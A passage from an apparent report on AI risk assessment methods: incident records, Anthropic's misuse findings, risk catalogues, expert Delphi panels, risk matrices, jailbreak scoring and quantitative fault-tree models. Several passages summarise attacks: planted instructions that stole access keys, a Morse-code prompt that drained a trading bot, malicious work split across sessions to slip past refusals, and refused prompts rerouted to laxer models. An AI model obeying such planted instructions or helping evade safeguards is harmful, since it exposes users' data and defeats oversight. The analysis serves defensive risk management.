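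Some harms rarely make the news. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* found no more than three reported incidents a year in the whole category of socioeconomic and environmental harm. It also classed few of the incidents caused by malicious actors as cyberattacks. Yet Anthropic alone banned the 832 hacking accounts that Guru and colleagues scored, all between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI to write malicious software. An account is not an incident, and many of these people may have harmed nobody, but the gap is much too wide for definitions to explain. Companies that suffer a break-in seldom publicise it and often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI.

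Incident databases can be used to find hazards even when they are incomplete, because the search needs only one good case of each kind. A single planted email that worked is enough to put planted emails on the vendor's list, however many others went unreported. But this does not help with ranking the hazards, because the number of recorded cases of each kind depends on what the press covers, and its interest shifts. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's data into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

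Compulsory reporting would do more to fix this than better searching, but most governments are some way from requiring it. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Near misses are the events the press is least likely to cover, because they caused no harm.

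### What developers see on their own platforms

The companies that run the models can see people's requests, including those from attackers who never make the news. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. Distillation hurts Anthropic's business more directly than it hurts the public, although the company argues that the copied models lack Claude's safeguards.

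Anthropic found the cases in several ways, many of them through its own investigators. An automated filter for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus spread more easily, and the company looked into who had sent it. OpenAI passed on a tip about a Kenyan operation producing fake grassroots posts in batches of 50. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner supplied the lead on a propaganda network in the Central African Republic.

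Much of the change was in who was misusing AI. By August 2026 Anthropic was seeing criminals and lone activists use AI agents in the same way as the spies it had exposed in November 2025. One French-speaking hacktivist went after 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. Conventional weapons were also a new category of misuse. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to help write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

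The biological cases are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic believes no company had published evidence of this kind before. The people involved were working scientists, and the company does not assert that they intended harm. It banned accounts for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service and for evading its controls. These cases count as misuse under this report's definition because Anthropic forbids such use, but they are weak evidence that anyone is building a weapon with Claude.

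The attacks on computer systems mostly used familiar techniques, which agrees with the American and British agencies' findings. More surprisingly, Anthropic reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. This is somewhat at odds with Guru and colleagues' finding that the most dangerous attackers left successive stages to agents. Perhaps autonomy lets an attacker reach more victims, while the damage to each depends on other things. Anthropic suggests something similar, and a vendor should be wary of using an attacker's reliance on agents to measure how bad the attack will be.

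Marchal and colleagues' collection shows simple impersonation, while these cases, two years later, show automated attacks. The difference is partly a real change in misuse, since agents could do much less in 2023, and partly a result of using a developer's logs instead of media reports. The media reports of 2026 still look much like those Marchal and colleagues used, with scams, faked politicians and sexual images making up 64 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch.

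### What a provider cannot see

A developer sees only its own users, and only some of what they do. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't follow an influence operation once the posts leave its platform, so it has to rely on outside research to find out how many people read them, which in most cases was very few.

People blocked by one developer can also switch to another model. The biology request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers. Its operator was back within days of being banned and changed the service so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a national surveillance system, but the finished system runs on a local model, so closing the account did not stop it. If a certain kind of request disappears from developers' misuse reports, people may still be making it to other models.

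Sharing information helps with this, as the Kenyan tip shows, and developers, unlike everyone else, can see an operation while somebody is still planning it. But sharing among companies cannot reveal what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider is monitoring them. Casper expects terrorists to use these models, among others.

Anthropic says that it chose its cases because they were notable and that they are not typical. Its staff also built its filters to find particular kinds of misuse, so the filters may miss others. The coding agent's vendor can therefore use the cases to learn what is possible, but not to estimate what share of its own customers might be hostile.

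### From recorded cases to the coding agent

The vendor can use these records without knowing how often such incidents happen. For each incident involving a similar system, it asks whether the same thing could happen with the coding agent. Most of the cases below are based on press accounts, and some details remain allegations.

| What happened | Source | What the vendor should check |
|---|---|---|
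| A criminal planted instructions in an AI company's test environment, which handed over its access keys | Anthropic | Which passwords and keys can the agent reach from the test machine? |
| A user reportedly hid a request in Morse code and got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens | Atherton | Does the email filter catch instructions in code or in another language? |
| Meta's support bot reportedly let attackers take over well-known Instagram accounts | Atherton | Can a persuasive message get the agent to change who has access to something? |
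| An AI agent inside Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to the wrong employees | Atherton | Could one team learn another team's secrets by asking about the code? |
| Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit, and he later recovered them | OECD | Can the agent delete anything that has no backup? |

The stolen access keys add a hazard that none of the earlier methods produced. The attack tree covered only intruders who want to use the agent to harm the customer. Anthropic describes criminals who want the AI access itself. They can sell a stolen key, run their own attacks at the owner's expense, and make those attacks appear to come from the owner. The Morse code trick and the leaked secrets were easier to foresee, but a manager who doubts that anyone would try them is more likely to pay for a fix after reading about a real case.

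The record also supports one guess in the tree, that a hostile customer might divide forbidden work into pieces that look harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from one Iranian attacker, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker spread the work over small sessions. The vendor therefore needs to look for suspicious patterns across a customer's sessions as well as in single requests.

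### A catalogue of other people's worries

A new product has no incidents of its own, and some hazards have never caused an incident anywhere. In either case, the vendor can turn to a catalogue of risks that other people have thought of. Piorkowski and colleagues drew their five examples from IBM's catalogue. The largest catalogue is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on published classifications of AI risk.

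Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built *The AI Risk Repository* by searching academic databases under rules fixed in advance, asking the authors whose documents they found to suggest others, and following citations in both directions. This gave 43 documents, from which they copied every risk, with quotations and page numbers. They then chose the existing classification that fitted best, tried to sort all the risks into it, and changed its categories whenever a risk did not fit. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine more documents in December 2025, and the initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now lists more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

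The entries turned out to be of two kinds that would not fit in one scheme. Some were about causes, such as people making dangerous AI by mistake, and others were about specific problems, such as noisy training data. The group therefore sorted every entry twice. One scheme has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains such as "false or misleading information" and "overreliance and unsafe use". The other records how the risk arises:

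- Entity: does a human or an AI system cause it?
- Intent: is it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: does it arise before or after deployment?

Each question also allows "other" as an answer, for sources that are vague.

The best argument for using the repository is that a vendor that worked faithfully through a single published framework would typically miss two-thirds of the 24 subdomains. When the repository held 65 documents, Slattery and colleagues found that the average document mentioned only 8 subdomains and the most thorough mentioned 19. Only 5% of the documents discussed risks from several AI agents interacting.

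To use the catalogue as a checklist, the vendor's team first writes its own list of hazards. It then goes through the subdomains one at a time, asks how the coding agent could cause that kind of harm, and writes down a reason for each subdomain it dismisses. Most of the hazards from the earlier methods reappear. The planted email belongs under security vulnerabilities, and the developer who approves changes unread belongs under overreliance. But the catalogue also covers topics that engineers tend to skip. Under "unequal performance across groups", someone might ask whether the agent explains code as well to developers who write in Slovene as to those who write in English. Under "decline in employment quality", someone might ask what happens to junior developers who spend their days approving the agent's work.

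The causal questions make the search finer. With the "other" answers left out, they give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or 192 across the 24 subdomains. Many of these make no sense for a given product and take a few seconds to dismiss. For the leak of private information, four of the eight combinations might yield the following:

- Human, intentional, after deployment: an outsider plants an instruction in an email.
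- AI, unintentional, after deployment: the agent pastes a password into a message to a supplier.
- Human, unintentional, before deployment: an engineer leaves one customer's code in the data used to train the next version.
- Human, intentional, before deployment: one of the vendor's own staff builds in a hidden way to copy customers' code.

The dishonest employee was missing from the attack tree, which began with a finished product and looked only at customers and outsiders.

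Exposure to toxic content makes up 8% of the repository's entries and fraud 5%, but these shares only measure how often people have written about each. A later Delphi study, which polled experts in rounds, ranks the subdomains by seriousness.

### Why a full checklist can mislead

People who have worked through 24 topics tend to feel they have finished. OpenAI's search for systemic risks may be an example, since it found exactly the four that the EU Code had already named. A catalogue compiled from published classifications also inherits whatever their authors overlooked, and the search for those classifications followed citations, so it tended to find people who read one another's work.

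The number of subdomains stayed at 24 when the collection grew from 65 documents to 74. That may mean that the list is nearly complete at this level, or that the categories are so broad that any risk would fit. Almost any malfunction, for example, fits under "Lack of capability or robustness". The theft of access keys fits under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", but a team could read that heading and its description without thinking of keys.

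Slattery and colleagues offer the repository as a foundation for further work, and used that way it does little harm. It is better for a team to write its own list before reading the catalogue, because otherwise the list will probably resemble it. The vendor can also check its list against the next 20 reported incidents involving coding agents, by counting how many were already in its risk register and described specifically enough to act on. If 15 were, the register is missing about a quarter of reported incidents, and the vendor still doesn't know how many unreported ones it misses.

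## Ranking by judgement: expert panels, matrices and severity scores

A vendor that has searched for hazards in all four ways ends up with a long list in no particular order. For the coding agent, this list, called a risk register, might hold sixty entries, from stolen access keys to junior developers who learn nothing from approving the agent's work. The engineers may have time to deal with ten before the next release.

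Most organisations choose the ten hazards by asking experts, and there is a good case for doing so. Counts of past incidents mostly reflect what the press covers. Calculating expected harm requires a number for every step of a scenario, and when a hazard has rarely or never caused harm, experts have to supply most of those numbers anyway. If an organisation waits for better data, customers go on using the agent while its hazards remain unranked.

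People in a meeting influence one another. If the head of product speaks first and calls planted emails a theoretical problem, others may keep their doubts to themselves. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to remove this pressure while still letting people exchange reasons. Each participant answers alone and explains why. An organiser then shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and participants can revise their answers in another round. A junior engineer's argument is judged more fairly when nobody knows who made it. The rounds also clear up disagreements that are only about what a term means, such as when one person takes "data leak" to mean a single password and another takes it to mean a whole code base.

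Averaging many answers also helps, but it doesn't remove errors that the experts share. Suppose 100 experts' estimates of a probability are typically off by 20 percentage points, independently of one another. Their average will typically be off by only about 2 points (20 / √100). But if they all also guess 10 points too high because they spend so much time thinking about AI risk, the average will be about 10 points too high, no matter how many experts take part.

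### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to rank the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

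For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years. The scale defined each level for ten areas of harm, three of which were roughly as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
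| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

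| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

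The subdomain "weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception and hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse, a misaligned model or an accident. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems. "False information" means falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, since deliberate propaganda has its own subdomain.

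Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Even so, every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five had more than 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

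A ranking can depend heavily on the controls that people assume. When the experts assumed mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 points, to well below that of environmental harm, which was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual. Some risks may have fallen further than others because the experts thought them easier to deal with, or because their figures started higher and had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues also described the mitigations in only one sentence, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

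The panel also rated AI users and the wider public as most vulnerable to nearly all of the risks. It gave most of the responsibility for dealing with them to developers of general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among industries, it considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Two of its main concerns for finance were fraud and security flaws, so a vendor that sells to many banks could reasonably examine those first.

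### How five probabilities become one score

The mean severity in the study is a weighted average. The analyst multiplies the number of each level by the probability that an expert gave it, and adds up the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. Its expected severity is:

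0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

The chart also plots the chance of at least substantial harm, which here is 30% + 15% + 5% = 50%.

The formula treats the five levels as evenly spaced, but on the financial scale the step from 1 to 2 is thousands of dollars and the step from 4 to 5 is billions. If the loss at each level in the example is the smallest that level allows, the catastrophic level contributes $5 billion to the expected loss (0.05 × $100 billion) and the other four levels together contribute about $15 million. The catastrophic level therefore accounts for over 99% of the expected loss but only a tenth of the expected severity (0.25 of 2.55).

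If an expert moves another 5% of probability from negligible to catastrophic, the expected loss doubles, but the severity score rises only from 2.55 to 2.75. Average severity is therefore a poor guide to the risk of disaster, and anyone who uses the study's ranking should also look at the chance of catastrophe. The two measures rank hazards differently even in the top five, where competitive dynamics has a slightly higher severity than power centralization but a lower chance of catastrophe.

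### What the panel's numbers mean

The 21.5% chance of catastrophe is an average of some experts' estimates from late 2025, not a measurement. The 95% interval around it shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't measure whether such experts tend to be right.

The respondents' estimates may be too high for two reasons. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each of them rated the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. They also report that their results agree with estimates from forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that is a wide margin, since a risk of 20% and a risk of 2% would call for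 quite different budgets.

The rounds probably corrected this less than one might hope. Anonymity eases the pressure to agree with a boss, but it does not correct a belief that the whole panel shares. When experts came back for another round, their earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave a first guess unchanged. The panel disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe, and the revisions did not settle this.

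The probabilities also cannot be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not estimate the combined chance.

Another problem is that the levels of the severity scale do not match across areas of harm. A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic, and so do a million deaths. US regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths about 100 times as bad as the smallest catastrophic financial loss. Saeri and colleagues point out that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert thinking mainly about money could therefore assign a high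 chance of catastrophe to a risk that an expert thinking about lives considered moderate.

The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Pilot testers found that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year, so the team raised the catastrophic threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. The coding agent's small flaws cost a hypothetical $40 billion a year across thousands of companies. The first year's losses would fall in the gap, but the total over the study's five-year period would count as catastrophic.

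It is also unclear what the probabilities should be compared with. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarised the study on an online forum, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the numbers would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they would change little, Grilo suggested, AI may just have become associated with risks that exist anyway. His question can't be answered from the study, because it has no estimate of the risks without AI. The missing estimate matters more for environmental harm and inequality, which have many other causes, than for misaligned AI.

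The same survey also asked all the experts, whatever their field, to choose the three risks that concerned them most, and this produced a noticeably different order. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics and false information were missing from these five. Overreliance on AI came 8th among the concerns but 20th by severity. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5% (3 of 24), so even the most common concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

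The difference could come from people worrying about vivid risks outside their own field, or from concerns that the severity scale does not capture. Overreliance ranked 20th, but that is a bad reason for the coding agent's vendor to neglect it. Developers approving changes without reading them is one of the agent's main hazards, even if overreliance worldwide is unlikely to kill a million people.

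The study is most useful for broad groupings. The top five scores differ by only 0.05, so their order means very little, but a government that spends nothing on any of the five has reason to reconsider. A vendor would learn more from running its own small Delphi exercise. It could ask eight people, including someone from customer support and an outside security tester, to rate the sixty hazards on a scale based on what its customers could lose.

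### A ranking of AI crimes from 2020

For *AI-enabled future crime*, Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020) convened an earlier panel of 31 people from universities, government, the police and industry at a two-day workshop in London. The group sorted about twenty crimes by how much harm they would do, how much the criminal would profit, how achievable they were and how hard they would be to defeat.

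The highest group contained six crimes: faked audio or video that impersonates someone, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing messages, attacks on systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. The middle group included cyberattacks based on machine learning, military robots and poisoned data. The lowest included forged art, fake reviews and "burglar bots", small robots that would enter through a letterbox to look for keys. The participants thought burglar bots would be easy to stop, for example with a cage over the letterbox.

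The panel was right about impersonation. Scams and impersonation were the largest theme in Atherton's batch of incidents from mid-2026, followed closely by political influence. Driverless vehicles used as weapons, which the panel placed in the top group, have not become a common crime, and neither have burglar bots. The panel seems to have underrated cyberattacks, given the AI-assisted break-ins that CISA has reported.

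This comparison favours crimes that journalists notice, so it is only a rough test. The workshop also looked about 15 years ahead, so there is still plenty of time for crimes involving driverless vehicles to appear. The achievability scores are probably the most out of date, because language models that could write and run code arrived soon after the workshop. Scoring four criteria separately makes such a ranking easier to update. An analyst can raise the achievability score for cyberattacks without changing the other three, whereas a single "threat" score would have to be reassessed from scratch.

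### Cox's case against the risk matrix

Companies are much more likely to use a risk matrix than to convene a panel of hundreds. The matrix is a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating. Khlaaf and colleagues, for example, rated Codex's hazards this way. A simple matrix might look like this.

| | Low loss | Medium loss | High loss |
|---|---|---|---|
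| **High probability** | Medium | High | High |
| **Medium probability** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low probability** | Low | Low | Medium |

Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, if probability and loss are each scaled from 0 to 1 and divided into thirds, "medium" runs from 0.33 to 0.67. Risk A, with a probability of 0.35 and a loss of 0.35, falls in the medium–medium cell, rated Medium. Risk B, with a probability of 0.30 and a loss of 0.66, falls in the cell for low probability and medium loss, rated Low. Yet the expected loss is 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.12 for A and 0.30 × 0.66 ≈ 0.20 for B. Someone who followed the matrix would deal with A first, although B's expected loss is about 60% larger.

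The reversal happens because A is barely over both lines, while B is just under one line and near the top of its range on the other scale. Expected losses run from 0.11 to 0.44 in A's cell and from 0 to 0.22 in B's, so the two cells overlap. The matrix also gives every risk in A's cell the same rating, even though the largest expected loss there is four times the smallest.

Real hazards are seldom spread evenly across the grid. Frequent ones tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare, and Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than chance. If risks were spread evenly, and an analyst picked one at random from each of these two cells, the matrix would put them in the wrong order only about 2% of the time.

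Suppose that every hazard's probability and loss add up to 0.9, and that the hazards are spread evenly along that line. Those at either end, such as a probability of 0.1 with a loss of 0.8, are rated Medium and have expected losses below 0.16. Those further in, such as the one near B at 0.30 and 0.60, are rated Low but have expected losses between 0.16 and 0.19. Those in the middle, such as 0.45 and 0.45, are rated Medium and have expected losses of 0.19 or more. The two ends together hold twice as many hazards as the middle. So if the analyst picks one Low hazard and one Medium hazard at random, the Low one will have the larger expected loss two times out of three, which makes the ratings less accurate than a coin toss for ranking such pairs.

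Defenders of the matrix accept the arithmetic but say it assumes knowledge nobody has. No one can distinguish a probability of 0.30 from 0.35 for a planted email, so A and B are the same risk as far as the vendor knows, and multiplying such guesses only makes them look precise. In practice, people use a matrix to sort sixty hazards in an afternoon and then examine the important ones properly. It also makes them discuss probability and severity separately, and managers can understand the result at a glance. A sensible team moves any hazard near a boundary between cells into the higher one, which would put B level with A.

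That reply works well for A and B, but less well for the hazards that add up to 0.9, because many of those are far from any line. A better remedy is to change the scales so that each step multiplies the probability or the loss by ten. A hazard that is one step less likely and one step more severe then has roughly the same expected loss, so the designer can give both cells the same rating. The expected losses of two hazards in the same cell could still differ by a factor of 100. The designer can therefore use the matrix to choose what to look at first, but it is too coarse for choosing which of two neighbouring hazards gets the last of the budget.

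### Severity scores for jailbreaks

Some rankings cover weaknesses in a system's defences instead of whole hazards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards, and the hostile customer in the coding agent's attack tree needs one. Researchers report many jailbreaks, so a developer has to decide which to fix first.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach it and what damage follows. A high score does not mean that anyone will exploit the flaw, and attackers ignore most flaws. A second system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A third, SSVC, is a short series of questions that an organisation answers to reach a decision, such as whether to act now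 or keep watch. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from all three for scoring jailbreaks.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. These three criteria closely resemble three of the four scores in a draft that Anthropic published in the summer of 2026. The draft sets out how its four scores combine.

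Anthropic's draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It asks four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? This is uplift by another name. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences.
- Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
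- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker get hold of it? A jailbreak that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept secret gets 0.

If the capability gain is 0, the grader stops scoring and labels the jailbreak "informational". Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

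Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by some factor, as each step on the improved matrix multiplies it by ten. It can still give odd results. Suppose all four scores run from 0 to 4. One jailbreak gets a model to reveal one unknown flaw in software that half the world's companies use. It works only once and is hard to find, so it scores 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. Another gives beginners slight help with many kinds of attack and is all over the internet, so it scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. Most security staff would worry more about the first. The draft therefore lets graders raise a level, such as when a jailbreak reveals a novel, critical flaw in widely used software.

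The scores also go out of date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. OpenAI's "net new" criterion, by contrast, compares a capability with the tools of about 2021, so its baseline stays fixed as technology improves. Scores can also rise overnight, because posting a secret jailbreak online increases its discoverability. A vendor that uses these scores should therefore date each one and recheck the important ones.

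Even a perfect score would rank only some of the vendor's hazards. Anthropic's cyber safeguards do not cover fraud without a technical attack, or any hazard in which nobody has to get past a safeguard, such as the deleted test.

A more immediate dispute is over who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report, decide on their own when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers before release, so less well-connected researchers probably have a harder time. With a common scale, both sides would at least have to say which scores they dispute, but it won't make them agree. The two people who rated incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative did not agree very well about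 severity, even though neither of them had a product to defend. Before anyone relies on jailbreak scores, several graders from inside and outside the companies should score the same jailbreaks separately and publish how much their scores differed.

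## Ranking by calculation: quantified models of harm scenarios

Two graders who score the same jailbreak 2 and 4 may never settle their disagreement, because neither score predicts anything they could check. People who favour calculation want analysts to estimate how many attacks will occur each year, how often an attack succeeds and how much loss each success causes. Multiplying these estimates gives an expected annual loss, which analysts can use to rank hazards.

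Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make a detailed case for quantitative modeling of AI risk. They object that capability thresholds measure only a source of risk, so a developer that adds safeguards when an AI system crosses a threshold can't tell how much the safeguards reduced the risk, or whether they reduced it enough. Aviation regulators can judge this against a numerical limit. In the United States, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by one plane.

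Numerical predictions are also easier to correct than verbal ones. If analysts predict that AI will multiply the damage from some crime by ten, and the damage hardly changes, they have to find the estimate that was wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome. Numbers also make it easier to see where experts disagree. Two experts may both call fraud a high risk, one because she expects many clumsy attempts and the other because he expects a few sophisticated ones, and those beliefs call for different safeguards.

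### A fraud model with four estimates

An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose 100 criminal groups each run 10 fraud campaigns a year, 2% of campaigns succeed, and each success costs the victims $200,000. The yearly loss without AI is:

100 × 10 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $4.0 million

With AI, each group runs 15 campaigns and 3% of them succeed:

100 × 15 × 0.03 × $200,000 = $9.0 million

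The added risk is $5.0 million a year. If AI only saves the groups work, so that they run 15 campaigns but still succeed 2% of the time, the total risk is $6.0 million. If AI only makes the campaigns more convincing, so that they run 10 campaigns and succeed 3% of the time, the total is also $6.0 million. Each change alone adds $2.0 million, and the remaining $1.0 million comes from the extra campaigns also succeeding more often.

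Both estimates rise by half, so they contribute equally. But the analysts may know one much better than the other. Suppose they have watched the groups closely enough to be sure that each runs between 14 and 16 campaigns, but the success rate could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. Changing the number of campaigns within its range moves the total only between $8.4 million and $9.6 million, while changing the success rate moves it between $3.0 million and $18.0 million. The analysts should therefore focus on narrowing down the success rate. If it is below about 1.3%, AI has reduced the losses, perhaps because mass-produced messages are easier to filter.

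Unlike a red cell in a risk matrix, the model also shows how much a safeguard is worth. One that brought the success rate back from 3% to 2% would save $3.0 million a year, so it would be worth buying for $1 million a year but not for $5 million.

Writing out the calculation also reveals what the analysts assumed without thinking. They kept the number of groups at 100, but easier fraud may attract new groups. With 150 groups, the loss would be $13.5 million.

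### Fault trees and event trees

A single success rate doesn't show the separate things that must go right for a criminal to succeed. Nuclear engineers handle a similar problem by breaking an accident into smaller events and estimating the probability of each, an approach called probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

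An event tree works forward from a starting event, with a branch wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Suppose outsiders send the coding agent 1,000 emails with planted instructions in a year. The filter misses 10% of them, the agent obeys 5% of those that get through, and a check on outgoing messages misses 40% of the resulting attempts to leak data. The customer can expect 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 leaks a year.

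A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its possible causes. It looks like the agent's attack tree, except that the causes can include accidents. If several causes must all occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one occurs. For example, if the chance of a leak during the year is 86% by email and 50% through a web page, and the two are independent, the chance of a leak by either route is 1 − 0.14 × 0.5 = 93%. The event tree shows how much each safeguard reduces the risk, while the fault tree is better at revealing a route that has no safeguard.

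The multiplication is easy to get wrong because each number in an event tree has to be the chance of that event given everything that has already happened. If the filter and the agent run on the same language model, wording that gets past the filter is probably more likely to work on the agent too. The agent might obey 5% of all planted emails but 30% of those that get past the filter, in which case the customer should expect 12 leaks a year instead of 2.

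### From an attack scenario to a yearly loss

Trees describe how harm happens, but not how much AI changes it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that people working on AI often develop scenarios and estimates separately. Murray and colleagues propose a method that combines the two in six steps. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal a company's data, lock the originals and demand payment.

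Analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. One group's categories gave 560 combinations. The group dropped the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and favoured attacks that were already common or that AI seemed likely to help with. The remaining nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state.

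Next they break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They divide the chance of success further into stages taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and help defenders see where to concentrate, but estimating each one takes more work, and the stages can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall guess.

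The third step is a baseline, the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. For the ransomware scenario it is:

10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

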